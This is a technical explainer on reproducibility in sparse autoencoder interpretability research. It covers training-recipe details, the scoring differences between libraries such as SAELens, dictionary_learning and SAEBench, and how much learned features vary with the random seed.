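Anthropic's January 2025 recipe draws each decoder weight at random between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$, which gives decoder vectors a length of about 0.58 for any $n$. It then sets the encoder to

$$W_{\text{enc}} = \frac{n}{m}\,W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}$$

where $m$ is the number of features. The factor $n/m$ probably responds to a problem in the April 2024 setup, in which the starting error grew as the dictionary did. With $m$ random decoder vectors of this length, $W_{\text{dec}}W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}$ is roughly $m/(3n)$ times the identity matrix. Multiplying by $n/m$ leaves $1/3$, whatever the size of the dictionary.

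With the misprinted range of $\pm 1/n$, the starting decoder weights for a model with $n = 4{,}096$ are 64 times too small, and so are the encoder weights, because the encoder starts as a multiple of the decoder. The largest starting decoder weight would be about 0.00024. At the recipe's default learning rate of 0.0002, the first Adam step is nearly that large, so training would overwrite the random starting directions almost at once, whereas with the correct range it would take dozens of steps. There seems to be no published comparison of SAEs trained from the two versions, so the effect on features is unknown.

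The corrected page still leaves several things unclear, including whether the starting threshold is 0.1 or about 1.11. The encoder biases give each feature a starting firing rate of $10{,}000/m$, so the starting L0 is about 10,000 under either reading. But every active feature starts with an activation of at least 0.1 under one reading and at least about 1.11 under the other.

A rough calculation with $n = 4{,}096$ and $m = 131{,}072$ assumes that the activations point equally in all directions. The first reconstruction is then about 0.3 times as long as the input if the threshold is 0.1, and about 3 times as long if it is 1.11. A threshold of 0.1 looks like the more sensible starting point, but real activations are less evenly spread, so this is weak evidence about what Anthropic's own code does.

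The sparsity coefficient is also uncertain. Anthropic reports using values "around 10" and later calls 20 a reasonable default. The coefficient rises steadily from 0 throughout training, so it averages 10 if it ends at 20. That might explain the two numbers, but Anthropic doesn't make the connection on the page. SAELens uses 5 in its example. Three people following these instructions could train with coefficients of 5, 10 and 20 and all describe the result as Anthropic's method.

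The recipe also has an extra loss term to revive inactive features, which Anthropic calls the pre-act loss:

$$\lambda_P \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e^{t_i} - f_i(x)\big)\,\lVert d_i\rVert_2$$

The term's name suggests that it uses the encoder's value before the activation function, but the formula uses $f_i$, the value after activation, which is exactly zero for an inactive feature. As written, the term can lower an inactive feature's threshold but can't push its encoder toward the data. Using the pre-activation value instead would let it do both. Anthropic found the term extremely helpful against dead features, so the two versions could produce different numbers of dead features.

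Two other problems are easier to notice. The page gives the decoder matrix a shape that doesn't involve the number of features. The starting firing rate, $10{,}000/m$, also exceeds 100% for a dictionary with fewer than 10,000 features, so anyone testing the recipe on a small SAE has to choose a different rule.

### The optimizer

In principle, Adam makes the overall scale of the loss irrelevant, because it divides the average gradient $\hat{m}$ by the gradient's typical size $\sqrt{\hat{v}}$. With learning rate $\eta$, the step is

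$$\Delta = -\eta\,\frac{\hat{m}}{\sqrt{\hat{v}} + \epsilon}$$

Adam's small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and PyTorch sets it to $10^{-8}$ by default. Gao and colleagues found that SAE gradients can be so small that $\epsilon$ matters, and they lowered it to $6.25 \times 10^{-10}$ or less. If a weight's gradients are typically around $10^{-8}$, PyTorch's default makes its steps half the intended size. Averaging the loss over 768 dimensions instead of summing it shrinks those steps to about 0.13% of the intended size. This can happen even in a TopK SAE, where averaging would otherwise be harmless because there is no sparsity penalty.

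Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, depends on the loss scale in the same way. Anthropic's recipes clip at length 1. In code that averages the loss, the gradients are so much shorter that they might never reach that limit.

Learning rates vary widely. Anthropic suggested 0.00005 in April 2024 with batches of 2,048 or 4,096 vectors, then raised it to 0.0002 in January 2025 with batches of 32,768. In EleutherAI's sparsify, the default learning rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of features, so quadrupling the number of features halves the rate. Gao and colleagues found that the largest learning rate at which training still converges follows the same rule.

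Several of these choices seem to affect the speed of training more than the final result. Gao and colleagues found that batch size and gradient clipping substantially changed the error reached with a fixed amount of compute, but had little effect on the error at convergence. Removing the encoder bias from a TopK SAE slowed convergence slightly without changing the final error. Researchers often stop well before convergence to save money, which makes their SAEs more sensitive to these implementation choices. The tests didn't compare the features the SAEs learned, only their errors.

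L0 can also change while the loss barely does. Anthropic describes cases in which training twice as long with half as many features changed the squared error and L1 by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. Its team judged changes to the recipe mainly by the loss, and a change that passes that test can still alter which features are active.

### Two methods called JumpReLU

A JumpReLU SAE has to learn its thresholds, but a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves every feature's on-or-off state the same, so the true gradient of L0 is zero almost everywhere. Training code uses an approximation instead. If $h$ is a feature's value before the activation function, $\theta$ its threshold and $\varepsilon$ the bandwidth, then

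$$\frac{\partial L_0}{\partial \theta} \approx -\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \quad \text{if } |h - \theta| < \frac{\varepsilon}{2}, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Only tokens on which $h$ falls within half a bandwidth of the threshold contribute. According to its migration guide, SAELens version 6 raised the default bandwidth from 0.001 to 0.05 so that the SAEs respond more during training, and it raised the default starting threshold from 0.001 to 0.01.

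The wider window includes about 50 times as many tokens, and each contributes one fiftieth as much, so the gradient has about the same average but much less noise. With a narrow window, most batches may contain no token near a given threshold, and the occasional large gradient inflates Adam's estimate of the typical gradient size, which keeps the steps small. In that situation, a bandwidth 50 times as wide makes the average step up to $\sqrt{50} \approx 7$ times as large. An unchanged script that relies on the defaults can therefore produce an SAE with a different L0 after an upgrade.

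The settings in circulation now span a factor of 2,000:

| Setup | Bandwidth | Starting threshold |
|---|---|---|
| SAELens default before version 6 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| SAELens default from version 6 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| SAELens example with DeepMind's loss | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| SAELens example with Anthropic's loss | 2 | 0.1 |
| Anthropic, January 2025 | 2 | 0.1 or 1.11 |

In the discussion under *JumpReLU SAEs + Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one of the method's developers suspects that a constant bandwidth is too narrow for some features and too wide for others.

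The sparsity term also differs. DeepMind's original version penalizes L0 directly. Anthropic's uses $\sum_i \tanh(4 f_i \lVert d_i\rVert)$ instead, where each feature's term rises smoothly from 0 toward 1 as its activation grows. The JumpReLU trainer that Pach and colleagues copied from dictionary_learning penalizes $(L_0/20 - 1)^2$ by default, which pulls L0 toward 20 from either side. According to comments in the code, learning the logarithm of the threshold, as Anthropic does, gave poor results, and the trainer omits the original paper's learning-rate and sparsity schedules.

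These differences determine whether the method works with a modest number of training tokens. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a post announcing SAELens' version of the method, reports that DeepMind's recipe needs about 2 billion tokens. For roughly the first billion, L0 hardly falls and raising the coefficient seems to do nothing. The post's author never got the recipe to work on a toy model. With Anthropic's recipe, L0 responded to the coefficient as it does in an ordinary L1 SAE, training needed far fewer tokens, and the method also worked on toy models.

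On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU SAEs trained with Anthropic's recipe also seemed to beat BatchTopK at high L0 on sparse probing, a test of how well a few features can classify text. Someone who trained DeepMind's version for 200 million tokens would probably conclude that JumpReLU is worse than BatchTopK. This is one author's experience, not a controlled comparison, but it is the clearest case among these recipe choices of a code difference that could reverse a published ranking.

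Version 6 also removed ghost gradients, an older treatment for dead features, and several other options, so anyone repeating a study that used them needs an older version of SAELens. Pinning only the SAE library's version may not be enough to reproduce results exactly. Dictionary_learning's end-to-end test trains two small SAEs with seed 42 and compares their scores with stored values. According to a note in the test, which Pach and colleagues also copied, results vary slightly with the versions of other libraries, and the recommended versions for exact repetition are PyTorch 2.5.1 and NNsight 0.3.7.

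### Sparse kernels and approximate top-k

In an SAE with 65,536 features, 64 of them active, an ordinary decoder multiplies mostly by zeros. A sparse kernel, a low-level routine that runs on a graphics card, skips those zeros. Gao and colleagues made every large multiplication in training sparse except the encoder's forward pass, which in theory cuts computation by up to a factor of six. Without all their systems work, training at the largest scales could be ten times slower.

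T-Tech's *Flex SAE Kernels* provides fused TopK kernels, which combine several operations into one, and *Speeding up JumpReLU SAE inference with custom Triton* does something similar for JumpReLU decoders. OpenMOSS's library has its own kernels. *Adam Karvonen's Shortform* reports that dictionary_learning has none.

A correct sparse kernel computes the same sum as the ordinary code, apart from rounding. Rounding differences can accumulate over many training steps, so two runs with different kernels would probably end with different weights even from identical starting points. There seems to be no published measurement of how switching kernels affects the learned features, so it is an open question whether they would differ as much as they do between seeds. Testing this would take little compute.

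Approximate selection is a bigger change, because it can pick different features even in exact arithmetic. To train SAEs too large for one device, Gao and colleagues split the features across up to 512 devices and then found the $k$ largest activations overall. To reduce communication between devices, they capped each device's candidates at a capacity factor of 2, which presumably means twice its fair share. With $k = 64$ and eight devices, the fair share is 8 and the cap is 16, so a device holding 20 of the top 64 would lose four of them. That should be rare if features are spread across devices at random. But the cap makes the active features depend on the number of devices, which papers seldom treat as part of the method.

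EleutherAI's sparsify has an experimental option called GroupMax, which is a different method from TopK. It divides the features into $k$ groups and keeps the largest activation in each, which is faster than searching the whole dictionary. If the true top 32 were scattered at random over 32 groups, GroupMax would keep only about 64% of them, because some groups would contain several and others none. An SAE trained this way can adapt by spreading related features across groups, so its final quality may be fine.

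Libraries also differ in how they schedule $k$. OpenMOSS's library starts with more active features and gradually reduces the number, and sparsify offers a similar schedule as an experimental option. Two TopK SAEs with the same final $k$ may therefore have trained with different values of $k$ for much of the run.

### Low precision and ties

SAELens' maintainers don't know why SAEs often train badly in bfloat16, but rounding of the weight updates is a likely cause. In a decoder vector of length 1 for Gemma 2 2B, a typical weight is about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.021$. Near that value, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. An Adam step at a learning rate of 0.00005 is less than half of that gap, so the updated weight rounds back to its old value. Larger steps and steps on smaller weights still take effect, so training continues in a distorted form.

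The usual remedy is to store the weights in 32 bits and use 16 bits only for the multiplications. SAELens does this through its `autocast` setting, which the maintainers recommend for speed. Two papers that both report "bfloat16 training" may therefore have used quite different arithmetic.

Low precision also creates exact ties. Between 1 and 2, bfloat16 has only 128 values, so with tens of thousands of features, several can easily share the value in $k$th place. A top-k routine still returns exactly $k$ features, but which of the tied ones it keeps depends on the routine. A threshold treats all tied features alike. dictionary_learning's BatchTopK code tests for "greater than", so a feature exactly at the threshold is off. Testing for "greater than or equal to" would turn on the whole tied group. In 32-bit arithmetic such ties are too rare to matter.

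### The BatchTopK inference threshold

During training, a BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest $k \times B$ activations in a batch of $B$ tokens, so whether a feature is active on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. If it did the same at inference, the same sentence could have different active features in different batches. As Sam Stevens explains in notes on SAE activation functions, the SAE needs a learned threshold at inference to prevent this.

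SAELens saves BatchTopK SAEs as JumpReLU SAEs because a single threshold can approximate the smallest activation that BatchTopK keeps in a typical batch. A file labeled JumpReLU may therefore hold an SAE that was never trained with a JumpReLU loss. Such an SAE starts out with the same threshold for every feature, whereas JumpReLU training learns a separate threshold for each.

With a fixed threshold, L0 stays close to $k$ on text like the training data but can drift on other text, whereas code that still selects the top $k \times B$ has the right L0 by construction. *BatchTopK*, the post that introduced the method, describes selecting within the batch as a noisier version of the same threshold. The post also reports that putting the BatchTopK function into an SAE trained with TopK, or the reverse, performs poorly. Loading weights under the wrong SAE type is therefore a serious error, even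 though the weight matrices have identical shapes.

In the copy of dictionary_learning that Pach and colleagues released, the threshold starts at −1, and the SAE uses it by default outside the training loop. Until training replaces the −1, every positive activation passes. An SAE meant to have 40 active features per token could then have thousands, and its reconstruction error would not be comparable with that of a finished SAE. This can affect someone who evaluates a very early checkpoint, or who copies the weight matrices into a new SAE but forgets to copy the threshold.

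## Scoring the same autoencoder with two evaluation codes

If two groups read the same activations and score the same trained SAE, their scores should match apart from sampling noise. Any larger difference must come from the scoring code or its settings. In 2024, two researchers discussed such a disagreement on a public forum and made several wrong guesses before finding the cause.

### The exchange between Marks and Bloom

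Joseph Bloom, whose code became SAELens, had released SAEs trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, using texts of 128 tokens. Sam Marks, of dictionary_learning, scored the SAEs for layers 1 and 7 with his own evaluation code. His L0 and L1 values agreed with Bloom's, but his cross-entropy losses were much higher. This loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token when SAE reconstructions replace its activations. GPT-2's normal loss was about 3.3, like guessing among 27 equally likely tokens. With the layer 1 SAE, Marks measured 5.95, like guessing among about 380.

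Marks thought the bug was equally likely to be in his code or Bloom's. He could explain two smaller disagreements right away. Bloom's code didn't subtract the mean when it computed the variance of the activations, which made the SAEs seem to explain more of the variance. Marks had looked for dead features on only 8,192 tokens, so a feature active on one token in 10,000 had a 44% chance of being counted as dead.

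Marks first suspected that padding explained the difference in loss. Padding tokens are easy to predict, so including them in the average would have made Bloom's loss look too low. Bloom used little padding and wondered whether Marks had the wrong layer or different text. But Marks had already checked that NNsight and TransformerLens gave the same activations. When he reran his test on OpenWebText, the dataset Bloom had trained on, the reconstruction error fell but the loss at layer 1 rose to 6.45.

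Marks then proposed two checks. Bloom could score one of Marks's SAEs to see whether the two codes also disagreed about it. He could also run his loss code with the model's own activations in place of the reconstructions. If the result didn't equal the normal loss, the code that inserts the reconstructions would be broken.

When Bloom loaded one of Marks's SAEs, it scored very badly. Bloom's code subtracted the decoder bias from the input before encoding, and he believed Marks's did not. He added the bias to the input to cancel the subtraction, and the scores became reasonable. But Marks's code subtracted the bias too, and Marks had checked that the SAEs produced the same outputs in both codebases. Bloom tried his fix on all of Marks's residual-stream SAEs, found it helped only some, and withdrew the explanation.

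Logan Riggs, another SAE researcher, found the real cause when he loaded Bloom's SAEs. His scores were similar to Bloom's up to the 128th token but dropped markedly after it. Bloom's code scored contexts of 128 tokens, while Marks's accepted contexts of any length. When Marks limited his own code to 128 tokens, he reproduced Bloom's results.

Both losses were therefore correct, but they supported different claims. Bloom's SAEs reconstructed GPT-2's activations well on short texts but failed on longer ones, which GPT-2 itself handles well. Marks ran the same test on one of his SAEs for Pythia-70M. That SAE had also been trained on texts of at most 128 tokens, but it did not fail on longer ones.

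Marks offered two possible reasons. First, GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream, so activations after position 128 probably contain directions that were absent from the training data of Bloom's SAEs. Pythia instead uses rotary encoding, which acts inside the attention layers. Second, Marks had trained on texts of varying length, with padding on the left. Another participant thought the failure required both learned positions and short training texts, so changing either would prevent it. Bloom planned to train on longer contexts.

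Their squared errors also differed, but only because of scale factors. Bloom's code divided the error by the variance of the batch. Both researchers also averaged over the entries of each vector instead of summing, which made the errors 768 times too small for GPT-2 and 512 times too small for Pythia. Marks's error of 0.81 at layer 7 is about 622 when summed. Such factors change only the units of a score, unlike in a training loss.

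Marks was unsure which loss people should report, because the SAEs did work on the texts they were trained for. He suggested reporting it both at the training length and at arbitrary lengths.

### Explained variance, per token or pooled

Explained variance is 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance of the data, but libraries do the division in different places. Let $\mu$ be the mean activation vector and $N$ the number of tokens:

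$$\text{pooled: } 1 - \frac{\sum_n \lVert x_n - \hat{x}_n\rVert^2}{\sum_n \lVert x_n - \mu\rVert^2} \qquad\qquad \text{per token: } 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \frac{\lVert x_n - \hat{x}_n\rVert^2}{\lVert x_n - \mu\rVert^2}$$

The pooled version is the usual statistical definition. The per-token version gives more weight to tokens close to the mean. In principle the two can rank SAEs differently, as in this made-up example with two tokens whose squared distances from the mean are 100 and 4:

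| | Squared errors on the two tokens | Pooled | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE A | 10 and 2 | 88% | 70% |
| SAE B | 20 and 0.4 | 80% | 85% |

Stefan Heimersheim of Apollo Research reported that SAELens and the benchmark SAEBench were using the per-token version. He credited Josh Engels with pointing out the difference. On the real SAEs Heimersheim checked, the two versions were roughly proportional, though the ratio differed between layers, so rankings within a layer should rarely change as long as everyone uses the same version. Another forum user argued that the per-token formula had to be a bug because its denominators can be close to zero. Heimersheim treated it as an alternative definition and contacted SAEBench's developers about offering both.

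The discrepancy had spoiled one of his own results. He was testing whether SAEs reconstruct activations well only because the activations fall into clusters. He compared them with k-means clustering, which sorts vectors into groups and replaces each vector with the center of its group, roughly like an SAE with one active feature per token. On two layers of Pythia-70M, clustering seemed to explain up to 90% of the variance. Only SAEs with an L0 above 100 (more than 100 active features per token on average) matched it, which would have counted against SAEs.

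But Heimersheim had computed the clustering scores with the pooled formula and taken the SAE scores from a website that used the per-token one. He had also forgotten to subtract the mean, which inflated the clustering scores by roughly 3 to 8 percentage points. Marks had found the same mistake in Bloom's code. With both errors fixed, clustering explained 72–87% of the variance, which is comparable to basic SAEs but worse than better ones. Heimersheim no longer counts the result as evidence for or against SAEs. The conclusion changed because of the scoring code, since the SAEs' weights stayed the same.

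### Special tokens

A few unusual tokens can shift an average substantially. Suppose an SAE has 60 active features on ordinary tokens and 2,000 on the beginning-of-text token. In a text of 128 tokens, L0, the average number of active features per token, is 60 if the code skips that token and about 75 if it doesn't. Someone matching SAEs by L0 could therefore pair the wrong ones.

Pooled explained variance is even more sensitive to the first token. In the earlier example, the first-token vector is 30 times longer than the others and accounts for almost nine tenths of the text's variance. An SAE that reconstructs it perfectly but explains only half of the variance on each remaining token would score over 90%. The per-token formula would give about 50%, which is a reason to prefer it when the code doesn't remove special tokens.

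### Loss recovered depends on the baseline

Loss recovered compares the damage done by an SAE with the damage done by removing the activations altogether. Let $H_{\text{orig}}$ be the model's normal loss, $H^*$ its loss with reconstructions, and $H_0$ its loss after ablation (removal):

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_0 - H^*}{H_0 - H_{\text{orig}}}$$

Zero ablation replaces each activation vector with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the average vector, which usually does less damage because it keeps whatever is common to all tokens.

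Suppose the normal loss is 3.0 and an SAE raises it to 3.3. If zero ablation gives a loss of 9.0, the SAE recovers $5.7/6.0 = 95\%$. If mean ablation gives 6.0, the same SAE recovers $2.7/3.0 = 90\%$. If another paper reports 92% with mean ablation, its SAE looks worse than the one scored at 95%, but 92% corresponds to a loss of 3.24, which is lower than 3.3.

For a fixed layer and fixed texts, changing the baseline can't change which of two SAEs scores higher, because both versions of the score rise whenever $H^*$ falls. The order can change when a paper averages scores over several layers, because switching baselines rescales each layer's scores by a different amount. It can also change when someone compares scores from two papers, as in the example.

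Zero ablation also makes poor SAEs look good. In the example, an SAE that raised the loss twice as much, to 3.6, would still score 90%. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) discusses shortcomings of the usual definition and alternatives to it. The paper also warns that an SAE can do well on both L0 and loss recovered and still be useless for interpretability. For that reason, the study had people rate features without knowing which SAE each came from. Publishing all three losses is the simplest protection against mismatched baselines, because anyone can then recompute the score.

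### How SAEBench standardizes scoring

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, put the common metrics and several newer ones into one program with fixed settings. Its eight evaluations are:

| Evaluation | What it measures |
|---|---|
| L0 and loss recovered | Sparsity, and how well the model predicts text from reconstructions |
| Automated interpretability | How well a language model can predict where a feature is active from a description of it |
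| Sparse probing | How well one to five features can classify texts, for example by language or profession |
| Feature absorption | How often a general feature, such as "starts with S", stays off because a more specific one has taken over its role |
| RAVEL | Whether editing features can change one fact (Paris's country) without changing another (its language) |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes knowledge of biology but not of other subjects |
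| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few features stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting the features for one class harms only that class's classifier |

The program fixes most of the choices described above. It computes L0 and loss recovered on OpenWebText in contexts of 128 tokens, using zero ablation for loss recovered. All evaluations leave out beginning-of-text, end-of-text and padding tokens, because some existing SAEs were never trained on them.

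The same team trained over 200 SAEs as a reference set. The set covers seven SAE types, three dictionary sizes from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, and six target values of L0, on one layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The team trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, using dictionary_learning's algorithms. The set therefore compares SAE types within one library and can't show whether another library would produce the same ranking. The program can also score SAEs from SAELens, so someone could use it to compare rankings between the two libraries.

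Conventional metrics did not reliably predict results on the other evaluations. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the best loss recovered and ReLU the worst. Matryoshka SAEs, which train several nested parts of the dictionary to each reconstruct the input on its own, came fifth of seven but did best on five of the eight evaluations in the usual range of L0. Gated SAEs beat p-anneal SAEs on loss recovered but did worse on absorption.

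Loss recovered was a fairly good guide to the weakest type of SAE, since ReLU SAEs scored lowest on it and also did worse than the others on most evaluations. But large ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 were the best at classifying texts with a single feature. A library that improves reconstruction may therefore make the features no more useful, or even less useful.

The ranking also depends on the model. Matryoshka had a clear advantage on SCR with Gemma 2 2B but not with Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the smaller model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work.

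### A finding that reversed between releases

When Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) announced a test version of *SAEBench* in December, they reported that ReLU SAEs had less feature absorption than the newer types. They warned that the field had made absorption significantly worse by adopting TopK and JumpReLU. They reversed the finding in March 2025, after replacing the ReLU training recipe from *Towards Monosemanticity* with Anthropic's April 2024 recipe. With the new recipe, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of any type.

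After some inspection, they concluded that dead features had caused the earlier result. A specific feature that is dead can't take over the role of a general one, so an SAE with many dead features can score well on absorption because it has learned less. Both sets of SAEs were labeled "ReLU SAEs", but a difference in how they were trained had reversed a published comparison between SAE types.

The absorption metric also changed between the two versions. The December code counted only cases where the general feature failed to identify the token, and it required a single replacement feature to supply at least 40% of the activation's total signal for the token's first letter. The later code also counts partial failures and allows many features to replace the general one together. Absorption scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable, even for the same SAE.

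### Noise in the scores

The benchmark's metrics are largely reproducible with a fixed seed, as its developers intended. But many evaluations select texts or features at random, or train a small classifier, so their scores change with the seed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured this variation by scoring the same Gemma 2 2B SAE five times. Chanin is a co-author of SAEBench and a maintainer of SAELens.

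If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs scored once each must differ by about $3.93\,s$ before the difference is significant at the 5% level. The factor is large because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$. Some of the resulting thresholds are:

| Score | Mean | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, five features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
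| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, original version, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 features deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| SCR, 500 features deleted | 0.351 | 0.086 |

A disagreement between two evaluation codes matters only if it exceeds the thresholds in the table, and some coding choices cause differences that large. SCR and TPP add the SAE's reconstruction error back after editing features. Karvonen and colleagues left this step out of RAVEL because it often lowered the score by about 0.02, five times the threshold. A version of RAVEL rewritten to match the other two evaluations would therefore often give the same SAE a noticeably different score.

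The combined RAVEL score is stable because its two parts vary in opposite directions. One part measures whether the edit changes the intended fact, and the other measures whether it leaves other facts unchanged. Each part varied by almost 0.02 between Chanin's runs, while the combined score, which is their average, varied by only 0.001. Chanin's appendix swaps the names of the combined score and one of its parts, although his numbers fit the original definition. Someone who wrote code from that description would report the wrong quantity.

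Chanin recommends against using SCR or TPP. With 500 features deleted, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, and on synthetic data a perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained ones. SCR and TPP are two of the five evaluations on which Matryoshka SAEs did best, so the case for Matryoshka SAEs now rests mainly on the other three, absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. Similar SAEs were hard to distinguish even with the better metrics. Only seven of 34 scores separated four close variants of one SAE type with confidence, and four of those seven were conventional reconstruction metrics.

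### Repairs to the code

SAEBench has changed since its publication. Its documentation now lists a second version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin found this version the most reliable of the metrics he tested. The developers keep a frozen copy of the code that reproduces the paper's results. They also advise using the same batch size for all SAEs in a comparison, because batch size can slightly change some scores.

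Hugging Face's switch from tuples to plain tensors also broke RAVEL under Transformers 5.6.2. Here every run stopped with an error, so the bug could not produce a wrong score. Chanin patched it for his audit.

He also compared his results for one SAE with the scores that SAEBench's developers had published. Eight of the nine scores agreed to within 0.012. The exception was SCR with 500 features deleted (0.302 against 0.344), a score so noisy that the gap means little. This shows that other people can rerun the program successfully, but both sets of scores came from essentially the same code.

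### Errors that a shared benchmark can't detect

If everyone uses one program, a bug in it affects every score, and comparing papers will not expose it. The explained-variance problem came up after Heimersheim compared SAEBench's scores with numbers from his own code. Checking SAEBench against SAELens would not have revealed it, since both used the per-token formula and the two projects share several developers. A shared error can also leave the ranking of SAEs unchanged, which makes it harder to notice. Such an error does the most harm when someone compares a benchmark score with a number from another source.

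Shared settings have the same weakness. SAEBench computes loss recovered on 128-token contexts, so it would not have detected the failure of Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs on longer texts. The benchmark's own SAEs were trained on 1,024-token contexts, so its loss scores cover only the first eighth of those positions. Adding one run at the full length would take little compute.

A shared benchmark also can't guarantee that an SAE was converted correctly from its original library. Chanin took a working SAE and shuffled its decoder vectors, so that each feature detected one thing and wrote something unrelated. Automated interpretability and both versions of sparse probing gave it the same scores as the intact SAE, apart from noise, because they use only the encoder. Its RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. A conversion script that put the decoder in the wrong order could therefore pass three evaluations,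 but comparing the SAE's reconstructions of a few activation vectors in both libraries would expose the mistake.

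## Measuring how much features vary with the random seed alone

Seed variation is the baseline for comparing libraries, because runs from two libraries are unlikely to share more features than two runs from the same library. If two runs of library A that differ only in seed share 42% of their features, a 40% overlap between A and library B is close to the best possible result, though it would look low without the baseline.

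### Matching features between dictionaries

The order of the features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so a comparison has to pair them before it can score them. The usual measure of likeness is the cosine similarity of two decoder vectors:

$$\cos(d_i, d'_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d'_j\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. After computing it for every possible pair, researchers use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Sometimes this pairing doesn't match a feature with the one it most resembles. Suppose features A1 and A2 both resemble B1 most, with similarities of 0.90 and 0.85, while their similarities to B2 are 0.80 and 0.10. Pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.00. The algorithm instead pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total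 of 1.65.

Studies then summarize the matched similarities either as a mean or as the share of pairs that reach a threshold, usually 0.7. These are different quantities, as two made-up comparisons of four features each show:

| Similarities of the matched pairs | Mean | Share at or above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.90, 0.65, 0.60 | 0.775 | 50% |
| 0.99, 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.775 | 100% |

A mean similarity of 0.80 in one paper and a finding of 42% shared features in another may therefore conflict much less than they appear to.

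Two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so chance almost never produces a similarity of 0.7. But a threshold of 0.7 is a generous definition of "the same direction", because it allows an angle of about 46 degrees. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, chose it because their similarities fell into two groups, one high and one low. They also set a stricter condition than most later studies. They matched the encoder and decoder vectors separately, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

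Matching features one-to-one or taking each feature's nearest neighbor makes little difference to the result. Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same share either way. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared the sets of matched features under the two rules and found an overlap of about 98%. This makes nearest-neighbor matching a convenient substitute for one-to-one matching with the Hungarian algorithm, whose running time grows with the cube of the dictionary size, so that quadrupling the number of features makes it up to 64 times slower.

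Dead and duplicate features can distort the scores more. A dead feature's direction is more or less arbitrary, so it matches nothing and lowers the mean. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) deals with this by dropping features whose encoder and decoder vectors have a similarity of 0.1 or less. Duplicates can raise the score, because a direction repeated many times in a dictionary is easy to match. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 12,288 features on CLIP, a model of images and text. One version of their method had 5,564 duplicates and scored 0.85. Another version, which penalized similar features, had one duplicate and scored only 0.78, although its dictionary is more useful.

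Some studies take the absolute value of the cosine, so two vectors pointing in opposite directions count as a perfect match. In an SAE whose activations can't be negative, these are different features, because one adds what the other subtracts. Such pairs are probably rare enough not to affect the averages much.

### How many features come back

Paulo and Belrose used EleutherAI's sparsify library to train their main pair of SAEs on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on 8 billion tokens of text. The data and its order were the same for both, and only the initial weights differed. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,072 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

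Training more SAEs yields counterparts for some of the remaining features, but slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. As SAEs are added, a power law that levels off above zero fits the decline in this share better than one that falls to zero, which suggests that some features would remain unique however many SAEs one trained.

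The other large measurement gives a higher number. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream, with 16,384 features and $k = 64$. For each feature of one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder vector with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's own. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. Roughly half the features had a match in at least 95% of them, and about a tenth had a match in at most 5%.

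Averaging these rates over features gives the average share of features that two runs have in common, so the 75% can be compared with the 42%. The two figures still come from different experiments. Gerasimov and colleagues ignored the encoder vectors, used half as many features and a different model, trained on the residual stream, and added an auxiliary loss to revive dead features. Nobody seems to have worked out how much each difference contributes to the gap.

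Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, measured the mean absolute similarity of matched decoder vectors. For TopK SAEs, it was 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma 2 2B. They present this as evidence that high consistency is attainable, contrary to Paulo and Belrose's more pessimistic reading. However, a mean of 0.80 is compatible with a large minority of features having no real counterpart. On Pythia, the mean was 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most common. Vector similarity also tracks meaning. When a language model rated how alike the explanations of two matched features were, from 1 to 10, pairs with similarities above about 0.58 averaged 8.3 and the least similar pairs averaged 1.7.

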